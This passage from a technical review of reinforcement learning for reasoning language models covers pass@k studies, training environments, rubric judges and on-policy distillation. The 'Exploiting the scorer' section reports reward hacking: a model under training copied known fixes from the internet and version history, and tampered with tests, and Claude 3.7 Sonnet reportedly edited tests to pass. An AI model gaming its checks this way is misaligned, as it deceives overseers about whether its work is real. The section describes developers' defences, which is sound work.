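| CodeContests (programming) | 19.7% → 25.8% | 63.1% → 63.7% | 23.3% → 21.2% | 55.7% → 54.9% |
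| BoxNet (planning) | 3.8% → 9.9% | 34% → 51% | 9.1% → 7.3% | 16% → 30% |

Pass@1024 fell in five of the six maths comparisons, in line with the results of Yue and colleagues, but the changes on AIME are too small to mean much. Qwen's lower score on AIME 2024 and higher score on AIME 2025 each come from two problems, which could easily be chance. Of the two 2024 problems that the trained model no longer solved, the base model had solved one only three times in 1,024 attempts and the other only once.

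The BoxNet puzzles give stronger evidence that RL can extend what a model solves. In these puzzles the model has to plan how to move coloured boxes to their targets, and both models solved many more of them after RL training on maths alone. One puzzle required the model to deliver three boxes, moving one of them to an adjacent square first. Gemma solved it in none of 1,024 attempts before training and in 749 of 1,024 afterwards. Its original chance of success was therefore probably below 0.3%, and RL raised it to about 73%. When the change is that large, it makes little practical difference whether RL taught the ability or brought it out.

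RL can also destroy an ability that a model often showed before training. Before RL, Qwen solved one CodeContests problem in 375 of 1,024 attempts, at least once by sorting the numbers first. The copy that also trained on 5,000 programming problems made 1,024 attempts at the same problem, and every program was too slow. Overall, this copy could no longer solve 22 CodeContests problems that Qwen had solved, but it solved 12 that Qwen had not, and its pass@1 rose from 19.7% to 31.6%.

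### Choosing a strategy and carrying it out

To see what RL had changed, Cheng and colleagues compared the strategies in Qwen's answers to 240 questions, using 16 answers to each question from before RL and 16 from after. A language model described the strategy in each answer and grouped similar strategies, and a second model checked the results. Two answers counted as using different strategies if they relied on different main ideas, such as simplifying an equation and searching through every case.

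After RL, the average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 (a drop of 0.58, with a 95% interval of 0.38 to 0.78). But 12.7% of the answers after RL used a strategy that appeared in none of the 16 answers to the same question before RL. On one programming problem, all 16 answers before RL compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the 16 after RL used binary search, a faster method that repeatedly halves a sorted list.

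These strategies weren't necessarily new to the model. If the base model uses a strategy 5% of the time, there is a 44% chance that none of 16 answers will use it. A second batch of 16 base-model answers would also contain some strategies missing from the first, so only missing strategies in excess of that rate could be due to RL.

In the mathematical model behind their scaling laws, Cheng and colleagues have an AI model first choose a strategy z for a problem x and then use it to write an answer y:

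π(z, y|x) = π(z|x) π(y|x, z).

In this account, RL favours the strategies that worked on the training problems most similar to the new one. In the limit of long training with a very small penalty for drift, the trained model uses only these favoured strategies and keeps the base model's relative preferences among them. Its chance of choosing a valid strategy is

P(valid and favoured) / P(favoured),

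with both probabilities taken from the base model.

Suppose the base model chooses strategy A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and only C works on a new problem. If training eliminates A and keeps B and C in the same ratio, the chance of choosing C doubles to 0.2/0.5 = 40%. If training eliminates C, the chance drops to zero. The same training can therefore help the model solve one problem and prevent it from solving another, depending on which strategies each needs.

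RL can also raise pass@k without adding any strategies. If a model solves a problem in 0.02% of attempts, it has about an 18% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts. If RL raises the success rate to 0.2%, the chance rises to about 87%. A higher pass@1024 therefore doesn't prove that RL has created a new strategy, and a lower one may mean that a strategy has become rarer without disappearing.

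The mathematical model assumes a fixed list of strategies, so RL can't invent new ones within it. It also assumes that the AI model's internal representation of problems stays the same during training and that the training problems don't overlap in that representation. The pass@k result also assumes that the right strategy always leads to the right answer. The analysis shows that changing the mix of existing strategies is enough to produce the observed gains and losses, but it doesn't rule out other changes in a real model.

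### Transfer from maths to other subjects

If RL on maths taught general reasoning, it should help in other subjects. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 open-weight reasoning models that did well in maths. Some had also improved at other tasks, but others had not. In controlled experiments, gains from RL carried over more broadly than gains from imitation, and RL did less damage to other abilities.

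Cheng and colleagues obtained more mixed results. After RL on maths problems, Qwen improved on 8 of 14 tests outside maths, and Gemma on only 4. On a planning test, Qwen's score rose from 54.3% to 66.1%, while Gemma's fell from 69.3% to 65.0%. On a test of calling software tools, Qwen's score fell from 30.9% to 22.7%, while Gemma's rose from 43.3% to 52.6%. In one case, Qwen made the correct tool call but then invented the tool's reply and repeated the call, so its answer counted as wrong.

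Imitation gave larger gains in maths than RL did, but larger losses on other tests. Cheng and colleagues trained both models on 40,000 solutions from a larger Qwen model. The smaller Qwen model's AIME 2024 score rose to 63.0%, compared with 33.1% after RL on maths alone, but it got worse on 10 of the 14 other tests, and Gemma got worse on all 14. Losing old abilities while learning new ones is also a central problem for continual learning.

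Transfer of skills between domains doesn't show whether reinforcement learning teaches new abilities or brings out existing ones. A model that improves at planning after training on maths may have learned a general skill, or it may have become more likely to use careful reasoning it was already capable of.

### How much RL depends on earlier training

Researchers can get closer to an answer by controlling everything a model learns before RL. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), from Carnegie Mellon University, does this with artificial reasoning problems built from basic operations. A program can check each step, and the researchers decide which problems appear at each training stage.

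In one study, RL could reliably carry a skill over to an unfamiliar context only if the model had seen examples of that context in pretraining, though a small number was enough. RL could therefore extend what pretraining had supplied but not entirely replace it.

They also tested mid-training, a stage between pretraining and RL that usually continues next-token prediction on a smaller set of better or more relevant text. With total compute held fixed, using part of it for mid-training before RL gave results 10.8% better than RL alone on the hardest unfamiliar problems.

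Experiments with ordinary language models suggest the same thing. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) describes earlier work in which mid-training on a small, high-quality reasoning dataset substantially improved maths performance after RL. In another project, including examples of useful thinking habits during mid-training improved the results of later RL. The review notes that these experiments used small datasets and narrow tasks, so it is unclear how well the benefits scale.

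There is more evidence that RL's results depend on earlier training than that earlier training sets a fixed ceiling on them. The results on artificial problems, the different responses of Qwen and Llama to the same rewards, and DeepSeek's failures with small models all show that the starting model affects what RL can achieve. The evidence for a ceiling comes mainly from pass@k on maths tests, but RL can raise pass@k on other tasks, such as BoxNet.

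### From small open models to frontier training

Most of this research uses models with at most 32 billion parameters, because RL is expensive. The runs are also short by industry standards. The longest run in Yue and colleagues' table generated about 460,000 rollouts, and Cheng and colleagues' main runs generated about 1.6 million each. R1-Zero's run generated 5.3 million with a 671-billion-parameter model, and leading companies have since increased RL compute greatly. Yue and colleagues leave open whether a model trained with more RL would eventually overtake its base model. Shao and colleagues limit their conclusion to the amount of compute used in open-source work.

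Frontier training also includes tasks unlike those in the maths experiments, where the model writes one answer and receives one score. In a long software task, the model can run a program, read the error message and try something else, so it receives information that wasn't in its pretraining data. Yue and colleagues suggest that this kind of interaction could help RL go beyond the base model's abilities, but they didn't test it.

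Companies also use outputs from RL-trained models to train later models, as DeepSeek did when it trained V3 partly on outputs from an early R1. If RL makes a rare approach common in one model, and the next model learns it from those outputs, RL on the next model can start from a higher level. Small gains could add up over several generations, even if RL in each generation only strengthened existing abilities. Comparing one base model with its RL-trained version can't detect this accumulation.

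Outsiders can't repeat these tests on most leading models because they don't have the base models. The small-model results are therefore better evidence of how RL works than of how far it can go. RL probably depends on a capable starting model in frontier training too, since DeepSeek saw this dependence at much larger sizes. The fall in pass@k may not carry over, because it varied with the task, the training data and the starting model even in small experiments.

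## Which tasks reinforcement learning can and cannot be trained on

RL trains a model by comparing scored attempts at a task, so even a very capable base model needs suitable tasks. The developer must be able to score the results reliably, reset the task, and run many attempts at once. Each score also has to arrive before the model in training has changed much.

GRPO needs several attempts at each task because it compares each attempt's score with the group's average. It can correct only for small changes in the model between an attempt and the update that uses it. Staleness is roughly the number of updates the model has gone through since it made the attempt. According to *Arctic-SWE* (2026), Xiaomi limited staleness to four when it trained MiMo-V2.6.

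Software engineering meets all these conditions. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes how the company packaged each task as a container, a self-contained copy of a software project with everything it needs to run. Every attempt starts in a fresh container. When the model finishes, a grader runs tests that failed before the original developers fixed the problem and passed afterwards, to check whether the model's repair works. It also runs tests that passed both before and after the fix, to check that the model hasn't broken anything else. The training system in *Sandman* (2026) adds a step, copying the model's edits into a second clean container for grading.

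### Coding and computer use

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI had improved more slowly at computer use (operating ordinary programs and websites as a person would) than at coding because a task must be "grindable" as well as easy to check. Success at computer use is often as easy to check as success at coding. An online order, for example, has either gone through or it hasn't. But while a thousand agents can work on identical copies of a software project, they can't all practise the same checkout on Amazon, because Amazon would detect and block them.

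Dylan Patel and AJ described similar obstacles a year earlier in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Websites interrupt agents at irregular intervals with captchas and other anti-bot checks. The virtual machines and browser connections also have to keep working for hours.

Developers can avoid the blocking by building copies of popular websites and applications, though Dwarkesh Patel considered this too laborious at the time. He expected computer use to improve quickly once models could build accurate copies themselves. He suggested that progress may also have been slow because pretraining includes much less good visual data than text, and because video fills a model's context window (the amount of material it can take in at once) much faster. The comparison with coding therefore can't show how much of the delay came from the difficulty of repeating tasks.

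A result from July 2026 fits his explanation. Microsoft AI's *Hill-Climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* (2026) reports that a coding model trained further in an Excel environment matched GPT-5.6 on the most common tasks, judging by user feedback. Microsoft owns Excel, so nobody could block its agents. But this is a company's account of its own product, and it doesn't show whether a model can operate an unfamiliar website.

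### Running a business and winning a court case

Dwarkesh Patel offers running a business and winning court cases as examples of skills that RL can't easily train. Both produce a measurable result, such as a profit or a ruling, but that result is a poor score for the work because a weak lawyer can win a strong case and a well-run company can fail in a recession.

Repeated attempts would remove much of this noise. If a thousand agents could argue the same case before the same judge, differences in their results would come from what they did and from chance, but real cases happen only once. A developer would need about 1,560 cases with each strategy to distinguish a courtroom strategy that wins 55% of cases from one that wins 50%, using the usual statistical standards (a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference).

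Slow feedback is another problem. If it takes two years to learn whether a model's actions succeeded, the developer will probably have replaced that model several times by then. Markets and competitors also change, so a strategy that worked at the start of training may no longer work by the end.

A simulated trial with a language model as judge would be fast and repeatable, but RL would teach the model to persuade that judge, which may respond to different arguments than a human would. Developers could also train on parts of the job, such as finding relevant precedents. *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, an article in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, suggests that OpenAI did something similar for its research agent, Deep Research, using RL to make the model more reliable at individual steps, and prompting and longer running times to combine those steps into a long investigation.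 Training only on the steps leaves out the strategic decisions that connect them, which may matter most in a business.

Scientific experiments fall in between. Patel and AJ point out that a model controlling a furnace's temperature gets feedback quickly, while work in biology or chip manufacturing cannot go faster than the physical process.

### How much a single score can teach

Software engineering has the longest attempts of the eight types of task in Microsoft AI's measurements, which Lambert's lecture slides reproduce. A turn is one action by the model, such as a command, and the response to it.

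| Type of task | Median duration | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 2 minutes | 1 |
| Questions about images | 2 minutes | 1 |
| Maths and science | 7 minutes | 1 |
| Tool use | 12 minutes | 13 |
| Competitive programming | 34 minutes | 1 |
| Web research | 51 minutes | 89 |
| Web development | 58 minutes | 104 |
| Software engineering | 93 minutes | 249 |

If each attempt at a software task takes 93 minutes, a developer who ran them one after another would get about 15 scores a day. Companies therefore run thousands of attempts at once, which is expensive. Microsoft AI's largest RL job used 4,096 chips to generate attempts and 768 to update the model.

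Ord's limit of one bit per pass-or-fail score applies no matter how long the attempt is. At a 1% success rate, the average is only 0.08 bits. Each success provides log₂(1/0.01) = 6.6 bits, but 99% of attempts fail, and each failure provides only log₂(1/0.99) = 0.014 bits because the developer could have predicted it.

Long tasks tend to have low success rates, which makes the problem worse. *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026) describes training in which software attempts averaged 37,000 tokens, against 4,000 for other agent tasks, and succeeded much less often. At a 50% success rate, a 37,000-token attempt yields one bit of information. At 1%, the model has to generate about 460,000 tokens per bit, more than 100 times as many as for a 4,000-token task at 50%.

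Developers respond by choosing tasks of suitable difficulty. Microsoft AI first runs 16 attempts at a task and runs another 128 only if the success rate falls within a set range. At a 1% success rate, most groups of 16 contain no success, so a filter that excludes tasks with no successes would usually reject the task. The developers of HyperCLOVA X instead used larger groups of attempts for software tasks, accepting the extra compute this required.

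One reply to the information argument, which Ord acknowledges, is that some bits are more valuable than others. If the model has already learned 1,000 equally plausible approaches to a type of task, identifying the best one takes only about 10 bits. Learning 1,000 unfamiliar facts would take far more. The limit therefore matters less if RL mostly brings out existing abilities than if it has to teach new ones.

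Small amounts of feedback produce measurable gains on software tasks. *Arctic-SWE* cites a project in which 80 updates with GRPO raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score from 32.6% to 37.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs.

Developers can also use denser signals. For its generated tool-use tasks, Microsoft AI has a language model divide each task into parts and score each part separately. Ten pass-or-fail scores could carry up to ten bits of information if they were independent, but in practice the parts overlap. On-policy distillation provides an even denser signal because a stronger model gives feedback on every token.

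It is uncertain whether simple scoring will keep working as tasks grow longer. In 2025, Interconnects estimated that attempts at maths and programming tasks used 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, and expected the next generation of tasks to need 1 million to 100 million. The case for optimism is that reasoning models turned out not to need scores for each step. The article leans slightly towards pessimism, partly because training on a task from start to finish isn't the leading method in robotics, where attempts are similarly slow and hard to repeat.

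Published runs from 2026 have mostly stayed within the older range. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) measured a median of 29,000 tokens per attempt in one software-engineering run, and only 1% of attempts exceeded 108,000. Lambert guesses that Microsoft AI's longer attempts probably use millions of tokens, based on their duration.

### Building and buying environments

Developers extend RL to more kinds of work by creating more environments. To make environments for coding, Microsoft AI began with 102 million pull requests, or proposed changes to public software projects. About 4.87 million met its basic criteria, such as including tests and a link to a reported problem. An AI agent built a working container for 2.08 million of these. Of those, 745,452 had usable tests, and 265,617 passed the final checks.

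Some of the remaining tasks still had descriptions as vague as "fix things", so the model would have had to guess what the hidden tests required. Another agent rewrote these descriptions. The company also generated new problems for containers that worked but had failed its quality checks.

Other kinds of office work have no public archive of solved problems with tests, so developers have to create the tasks. Microsoft AI used language models to turn plain-English descriptions into simulated services, such as a travel agency or a warehouse system, each with a database and tools. This produced more than 150 environments and 130,000 tasks. The grader can check the final state of the database, such as whether it contains the right booking. These services respond to commands from software and have no screen to operate, so they are simpler than the website copies needed for computer-use training.

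Companies also buy environments. A manager at Scale AI, which sells training data and environments, said in February 2026 that more than half of its training work involved RL, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier (Kantrowitz 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*). To train a model on banking websites, for example, Scale's staff have to anticipate nearly every step a user might take. Some software tasks cost more than $10,000 each, so covering many occupations this way would be expensive.

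### Rubrics and language models as judges

Many useful tasks have no answer key, but a judge, usually another language model, can grade answers with a rubric, a list of criteria it assesses one at a time. For HealthBench, a test of medical answers, OpenAI had more than 260 physicians write the criteria. OpenAI had already used a rubric and a model judge to train its reasoning models on safety. Patel and AJ expect rubrics to make RL possible in many more subjects.

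Microsoft AI uses this approach for instruction following, safety, honesty and style. On factual questions, a judge compares each answer with a reference and assesses how confident it sounds. The reward is highest for confident correct answers, lowest for confident wrong ones and neutral for declining to answer. For style, a simple scale of 0 to 2 worked better than finer scales or detailed rubrics for each prompt, which were easier for the model to exploit.

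The company's results show the limits of using a model as a judge. Its reward model, trained on human preferences, scored 87.8% of the answers that broke the safety policy at least 3 out of 5. If a safety score were just added to the total, a well-written unsafe answer could still earn a positive reward, so the company gives any answer that breaks the policy the minimum reward. Rubrics also encouraged longer answers with more formatting, so the company added penalties for unusual length.

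Human raters then compared Microsoft AI's finished model with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 1,276 everyday tasks. They preferred Microsoft AI's model in 49% of comparisons and Claude in 45%. On a scale from −1 to 1, the new model led by 0.11 on conciseness and relevance and by 0.08 on style, but the two were about equal on factuality and completeness. Raters also found them about equal on instruction following, even though the new model led by 69 to 50 on IFBench, an instruction-following test that a program can score. Gains on easily checked instructions may therefore not carry over to ordinary requests. The two companies' training also differed in many other ways, so only a controlled test could isolate the effect of rubrics.

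### Exploiting the scorer

Even when a program checks the answers, RL can reward cheating. Microsoft AI used a language model to look for cheating in its software training, and people reviewed the suspicious attempts. Because the tasks came from public projects, the model being trained sometimes found the original developers' solution online. It also found the solution in the project's version history, a record of past changes. These solutions passed the tests, so RL rewarded finding them as much as it would have rewarded a genuine repair.

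The company restricted internet access and deleted the history of every change made after the task's starting point. It kept the earlier history because consulting it is a legitimate programming skill. In some attempts the model tampered with the tests, so the company restored the test files before grading and hid the tests that decided the score. A model can still alter the software that runs the tests, and the company acknowledges that its measures don't easily prevent that.

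Such behaviour can persist in released models. Patel and AJ report that an outside evaluator found Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes edited tests to make them pass. Anthropic had identified and partly reduced the problem before release.

Exploitation of flaws in the scoring limits RL because a rising score no longer shows that the model is getting better at the task. More training gives the model more chances to find a flaw, and then makes exploiting it more common. According to Interconnects, long tasks with infrequent rewards are likely to be particularly vulnerable, since training can reinforce many intermediate actions that nobody has examined. Checking those actions takes more compute. *Arctic-SWE* reports that MiMo-V2.6's developers increased the compute for graders along with RL compute and the variety of environments.

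### The bet on general skill

Developers are betting, as Dwarkesh Patel describes it, that training on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of environments will teach models general skills, such as recovering from mistakes and making progress on a vague goal for weeks. A model with those skills could then learn an unfamiliar job from the material in its context window, so developers don't expect to build an environment for every job. If they are right, a model could become a good lawyer without RL on court cases.

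Laboratory tests and industrial training have both given mixed results on whether training on one kind of task improves performance on another. Microsoft AI found that including maths, science and competitive programming in training improved results on software engineering and tool use. Training on the longer software engineering and tool-use tasks neither helped nor harmed results in maths and science.

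The company's benchmark scores suggest that skills carry over only partly. Its model scored 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repairs similar to its training tasks, close to Claude Opus 4.6's 53.4%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, it scored 46.0% against Opus's 65.4%. Microsoft AI had not trained the model in environments designed for that kind of work. Its 46% score shows that some of its software training carried over, but the 19-point gap suggests that training on the task itself still matters. Differences in the base models and test set-ups could also explain part of the gap.

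The Excel model's result is similarly ambiguous. Microsoft AI cites it as evidence that coding ability can transfer to office work, but the model first received further RL in Excel. Training a model in the same Excel environment without the coding stage would show how much that stage contributed.

Patel and AJ give a more striking example of transfer. OpenAI's o3 could work out where a photograph was taken, although they say OpenAI had not explicitly trained it to. But Epoch AI found that reasoning models gained little on GeoBench, which tests the same skill, so o3's performance may owe more to zooming in on images and using other tools.

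The Scale AI manager told Kantrowitz there was proof of some generalization but also "fundamental limitations". His company benefits if customers believe they need a separate environment for each task. But he also says that AI developers are increasingly specialising in different kinds of work, which would make less sense if training in one area improved all the others equally.

Dwarkesh Patel doubts that skills learned on short tasks will extend to very long ones. He cites a remark by Amodei that a model trained on short contexts may do worse when users give it long ones, though Patel admits he may be reading too much into it. Amodei was explaining a technical problem with long inputs, so his remark is weak evidence about whether a model can learn to plan. A more direct reason for doubt is that nearly all the evidence of transfer comes from computer tasks that give feedback within hours.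 If skills spread only to similar tasks, developers can keep extending RL to more office work, one environment at a time, but they will need another way to train models for work whose results take years to appear.

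## How training recipes changed after the first reasoning models

As developers built more environments, they had to decide how to train a single model on all of them. Their technical reports describe the methods they chose for released models, but rarely show how much each training stage contributed.

### From three stages to a dozen models

OpenAI's InstructGPT established a three-step recipe in March 2022: imitation, training a reward model, and RL against that model with PPO. Lambert describes the 2024 recipes, such as those for Llama 3 and Tülu 3, as mature versions of this one with extra stages. Tülu 3, an open project he worked on, gave RLVR its name. Its developers used PPO to reward correct answers without damaging the model's general abilities. R1 then made large-scale RL the central stage in 2025.

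Lambert thinks recipes have changed more in the past year than in the three years before it. For example, in December 2025, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) described Nvidia's first attempt to scale up RL, which used imitation, then RL on all environments at once, then RLHF. Six months later, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) kept the imitation and mixed RL stages but added more than ten separately trained specialist models, which Nvidia then merged into one.

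Nvidia's reason was that each kind of task makes up only a small part of a mixed run. Ultra's RL batches held 8,192 rollouts, 16 per task, so each batch covered 512 tasks. An even split among the roughly 15 kinds of task Nvidia lists would give each kind about 34 tasks per batch. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) adds a second reason, a "see-saw" effect in which improving one skill makes others worse.

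Xiaomi's solution has three stages. The model first imitates general examples. The company then trains specialists separately, mostly with RL, in fields such as maths, coding and web search. Finally, a single student model learns from all the specialists. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a similar recipe with more than ten teachers. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists two more models built similarly, Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2, and *Micius-Flash* (2026) merges four specialists.

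The new recipe still uses the older methods. Nvidia's chat specialist went through several rounds of RLHF, much as InstructGPT did, but with a stronger reward model. Nvidia made this reward model as large as Ultra itself because it had found that larger models increasingly exploited smaller ones. For tasks without a simple check, DeepSeek replaced the conventional reward model, which outputs a single number, with the model in training, which grades answers against rubrics. RL improves both its grading and its answers.

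### How on-policy distillation works

A developer could merge specialists by averaging their parameters, but Xiaomi warns that this often trades one ability for another. The student could also imitate answers the teachers have already written, but it would then practise only on their text and never learn to recover from its own mistakes.

On-policy distillation avoids this by training the student on text it generated itself. The student attempts a task, and the software selects the teacher for that field. The teacher then calculates the probability it would have given each token in the attempt, given the tokens before it. This takes one pass through the text, and the teacher doesn't have to generate any. Training then makes a token more likely if the teacher gave it a higher probability than the student did, and less likely if the teacher gave it a lower one.

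Let π be the student, π_T the teacher, yₜ the token at position t, and sₜ the task plus everything the student wrote before that token. The token's advantage is

Aₜ = log( π_T(yₜ|sₜ) / π(yₜ|sₜ) ).

Averaged over the tokens the student might write, this equals minus the reverse KL divergence,

D_KL(π ‖ π_T) = Σᵥ π(v|sₜ) log( π(v|sₜ) / π_T(v|sₜ) ),

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the two models give every token the same probability, and positive otherwise. Training on these advantages therefore pulls the student towards the teacher. The divergence is called "reverse" because it weights each token by the student's probability, whereas the forward version uses the teacher's.

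*Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) calls the method a single-line modification of GRPO because this log-ratio replaces the advantage that GRPO calculates from a group of scores. The software for generating attempts and updating the model stays much the same.

### A worked example

Suppose a coding agent has to choose its next command. The student and teacher give these probabilities:

| Next command | Student | Teacher | Advantage |
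|---|---|---|---|
| edit | 60% | 20% | log(0.2/0.6) = −1.10 |
| test | 30% | 70% | log(0.7/0.3) = +0.85 |
| search | 10% | 10% | log(0.1/0.1) = 0 |

The reverse KL divergence is 0.6 × 1.10 − 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.41. If training changes the student's probabilities to 30% for "edit" and 60% for "test", the divergence falls to 0.03. GRPO could have made the sensible choice, "test", less likely because the attempt failed for another reason.

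If the student had given "test" a probability of only 0.1%, the advantage would be large, at +6.55, but the student would write the token about once in every thousand visits to that point. Like RL, on-policy distillation is therefore slow to teach anything the student almost never does.

Developers disagree about how to calculate the signal. Nvidia and Xiaomi compare the two models' probabilities only for the token the student wrote. In the example, this gives a noisy estimate of the divergence, with a standard deviation of 0.88 around an average of 0.41. DeepSeek considers such noise a common cause of unstable training, so at every position it compares the probabilities for all of the roughly 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary. Nvidia tried comparing whole distributions but found no benefit and got consistently worse results on some tests of agents. It suspects that a teacher's full set of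 probabilities becomes unreliable on text the teacher would rarely write.

Micius-Flash uses the forward divergence over the teacher's 32 most likely tokens and groups the rest together. This divergence weights tokens by the teacher's probability, so it can quickly raise the probability of a token that the student rarely produces. But the student still has to generate text that reaches the point where that token is useful.

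### How its signal and cost compare with RL's

Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, the blog post that became the standard reference for the method, uses an arithmetic problem to show how little a model learns from a single score. A student model trained with RL learns that its answer, "21", is wrong, but not whether it used the wrong order of operations or made an arithmetic error.

Distillation also needs fewer attempts per update. Nvidia used 1,024 attempts in each distillation batch, one for each task, compared with 8,192 in its mixed RL stage. Extra attempts at the same task brought no benefit because the method doesn't compare them with one another. Total compute also depends on the length of each attempt, however, and Nvidia allowed up to 192,000 tokens per attempt during distillation, compared with up to 64,000 during mixed RL.

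Estimates of the saving vary widely. McKay's *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models* reports that the company matched RL's results with roughly a tenth of the compute, reaching 70% on AIME 2024, although its headline gives a factor of 30. The blog post *On Policy Distillation* (2026) reports a gain of 50 to 100 times by Thinking Machines.

Whether distillation is cheaper than RL depends on whether the comparison includes the cost of training the teacher. If RL costs 100 units and distillation costs 10, a developer who has to train the teacher first pays 110 units, more than for RL alone. Distillation saves money when a suitable teacher already exists or can serve several students. The 2026 recipes instead use distillation to combine specialist models without losing what each one learned.

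Nvidia's results show how well this worked for Nemotron 3 Ultra:

| Test | After imitation | After mixed RL | After distillation | Specialist teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 34.5 | 44.5 | 54.0 | 50.0 |
| TauBench Telecom (customer service) | 55.7 | 82.7 | 92.9 | 94.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 63.5 | 65.8 | 71.7 | 72.5 |
| GDPval (office work) | 23.2 | 28.9 | 46.7 | 49.5 |
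| BrowseComp (web research) | 14.3 | 31.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (competitive programming) | 85.5 | 87.4 | 89.0 | 92.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 19.7 | 25.6 | 26.7 | 32.1 |

Across the 11 tests for which Nvidia reports these stages, mixed RL added an average of 12.1 points and distillation added another 9.3. The distillation figure includes whatever the teachers had gained from their own training, much of which was RL.

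Xiaomi's student did even better against its teachers. On the six tests where the best teacher was trained with RL, the student matched or beat that teacher on five and finished 0.8 points behind on the sixth, SWE-bench Verified. Its score on AIME 2025 rose from 89.3% to 94.1%, just above the teacher's 93.9%. On BrowseComp, where the best teacher was trained by imitation, the student gained only 2.9 of a possible 9.2 points. It also lost 3.9 points on a creative writing test, for which Xiaomi had no teacher better than the student itself.

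Nvidia's explanation for such uneven results is that distillation works best when the teacher is better at choosing among things the student already does, such as which tool to use or when to admit uncertainty. On Humanity's Last Exam, distillation closed only 17% of the gap between the student and its teacher. The teacher had learned from solutions by DeepSeek's V4-Pro that the student had never seen, so it could solve problems with reasoning the student rarely produced.

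To bring the student closer to its teachers, Nvidia had it briefly imitate some of their training data before distillation. Distillation closed 86% of the gap on GDPval with this warm-up and 31% without it. On Humanity's Last Exam, the warm-up made almost no difference. Imitation therefore contributed to the gains in office work and web research, but Nvidia's comparison doesn't include a student that had only the warm-up, so it can't show how much.

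Longer distillation doesn't always help. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that some scores peaked within a few steps and then declined. Nvidia used the method for Super but not for Lightning. Long tasks are another difficulty. Nvidia trained Ultra mostly on single turns taken from agent tasks, because complete attempts vary so much in length that mixing them with maths problems wastes computing time. *On Policy Distillation* also describes research that found the token-by-token signal brittle over long tasks.

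### Whether distillation replaces RL

The strongest case for replacing RL comes from DeepSeek, which says that on-policy distillation "entirely replaced" the mixed RL stage it had used for V3.2. But DeepSeek still trained each specialist teacher with GRPO, an RL algorithm, before merging the specialists through distillation in the final stage.

Some teacher models didn't need RL of their own. Nvidia trained its web-search specialist by imitation, and on five of Xiaomi's 12 tests the best available teacher was the student model itself before distillation. RL had produced the best teacher on six of the other seven, including those for maths, programming and tool use, where reasoning models had advanced most.

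A student can also go beyond its teachers. Nemotron 3 Ultra beat its command-line specialist by 4 points on Terminal-Bench, and Nvidia thinks skills from the office-work specialist may have helped. Xiaomi allows for this by adding an ordinary RL signal to the teacher's:

Aₜ = log( π_T(yₜ|sₜ) / π(yₜ|sₜ) ) + α A_outcome,

where A_outcome is an advantage based on the result, such as GRPO's, and α sets its weight. If the student succeeds in a way the teacher would have considered unlikely, the second term can still reinforce the attempt.

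A developer could repeat the cycle by training better specialists from the merged student and merging them again. Nvidia repeated it once. The first round of distillation raised the 11 scores by an average of 8.1 points and the second by 1.2, although the second round reused some of the first round's teachers. One repetition is too little to show whether the gains would keep shrinking.

### Mid-training and second-hand reasoning

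Developers also changed what a model learns before post-training, partly through mid-training. MiMo-V2-Flash was trained on 22 trillion tokens of general text, then on 4 trillion tokens with more code and about 5% synthetic reasoning data (roughly 200 billion tokens). A final trillion tokens extended the length of text it could handle. DeepSeek added agentic data (records of models using tools to complete tasks) to V4's mid-training. Nvidia used higher-quality material for the last quarter of Ultra's pretraining.

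Nvidia tested one such addition, synthetic questions and answers, on its own by training a base model on another 100 billion tokens with and without them. The synthetic data raised the score on GPQA from 30.8% to 41.9%, while average maths performance barely changed. Nvidia had modelled the questions on the training portions of public test sets, so part of the gain may reflect familiarity with the format.

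These changes make the base model a less useful baseline than it was for R1-Zero. MiMo-V2-Flash's base model solved 35.3% of the AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 before any post-training, compared with 21.6% for the base model of DeepSeek's V3.1. Those problems had been public for some time, so the scores are uncertain. But a base model trained on billions of tokens of worked reasoning gives RL more to strengthen, and the improvement during RL no longer measures everything that RL has contributed.

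Much of that reasoning comes from models that RL had already improved. Developers save a model's reasoning traces (its chain of thought and any tool use) and train later models to imitate them. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, Nvidia collected traces from DeepSeek's models, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B and several other Chinese models.

Nvidia trained its general reasoning specialist partly on another model's maths solutions, and the specialist nearly matched that model on a hard maths test. The company selected about 95,000 maths problems, had DeepSeek's V4-Pro solve them repeatedly, and kept the 545,000 solutions that another model judged correct. It combined these with science, programming and other material into a training set of 40 billion tokens. After imitating this set and undergoing further RL, the specialist rose from 68.9% to 85.4% on the test, Apex Shortlist, where V4-Pro scored 85.5%.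 The later RL focused on subjects such as the humanities and sociology, but Nvidia reports that it improved results in every field.

In *Lecture 7*, Lambert argues that synthetic data became reliable enough for post-training only with models as capable as GPT-4, and that the leading models now depend on it. He also observes that a reasoning model's core training has traditionally been either a large RL run or imitation of a model that had one. His list of 2025 reasoning models includes K2-V2, a 70-billion-parameter model post-trained entirely by imitation. As with Phi-4-reasoning, the quality of the examples it imitates may come from another developer's RL.

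### Pretraining after GPT-4.5

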